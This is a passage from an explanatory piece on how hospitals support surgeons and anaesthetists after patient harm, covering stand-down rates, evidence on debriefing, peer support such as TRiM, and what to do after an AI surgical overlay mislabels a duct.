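The Royal College of Anaesthetists recommends that, after an unexpected death or a critical event that harms a patient, hospitals assume the staff involved are unfit to work for the rest of the shift and let them stop if at all possible. In its registry, the team stood down or ended the list or shift early in only 22% of cases. Stopping is hardest in emergency surgery, where the next patient may have a burst bowel, so the hospital needs a second surgeon it can call in.

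Debriefing is more common. Teams in the registry had held or planned a debrief after 53% of arrests, and most debriefs took place immediately. Clinicians often like them. Of 313 comments in *Comparing human vs. machine-assisted analysis to develop a new approach*, 194 described a positive experience and 76 a negative one. But debriefing can do harm even when people like it. In a randomised trial by Bisson and colleagues, 26% of burns patients who had early psychological debriefing later had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of those who had no debriefing. The trial is a reason not to press people to relive an event, but because its participants were patients rather than staff, it is not evidence against every team discussion.

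The college therefore recommends a short check on how everyone is and a factual discussion of what happened, followed later by an optional debrief. After an AI failure, staff could use the factual discussion to decide whether the device is safe for the next patient and who will save the recordings. Before that discussion, they should write down what they remember seeing, because talking in a group can change people's memories. *The impact of a fellow-driven debriefing program after pediatric cardiac arrests* reports that teams discussed equipment in 51% of 63 debriefings. The programme raised the debriefing rate from 75% in its first ten months to 94% in its last nine, so regular debriefing is achievable. In *Practice of debriefing of critical events*, Portuguese anaesthetists cited lack of time, too few trained facilitators and fear of their peers' judgement as obstacles.

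### Support from colleagues

In the pooled surveys, 72.5% of surgeons talked to a colleague after an adverse event, while 11.3% had formal counselling or other professional help. Peer support programmes build on this habit. One of them, Trauma Risk Management (TRiM), began in the British armed forces and aims to identify colleagues at higher risk of lasting distress, support them early and direct them to professional help if they need it. British anaesthetists' teams reported using TRiM after only 2 of the 881 arrests.

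Bryan and colleagues describe early findings on peer support as favourable, with many participants reporting a better safety and support culture in their departments. This shows that staff value such programmes, but it doesn't show that staff recover sooner or stay in their jobs longer. Simply comparing people who had support with those who didn't could be misleading. In the registry, 29 of the 30 anaesthetists whose later work suffered had informal support from colleagues, compared with 62% overall, most likely because colleagues noticed they were struggling and offered help.

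After the gallbladder operation, the woman's surgeon may get the most useful support from another surgeon who has seen the overlay colour the wrong duct. That colleague should not sit on the review, so that the woman's surgeon can talk without worrying that her words will be used as evidence.
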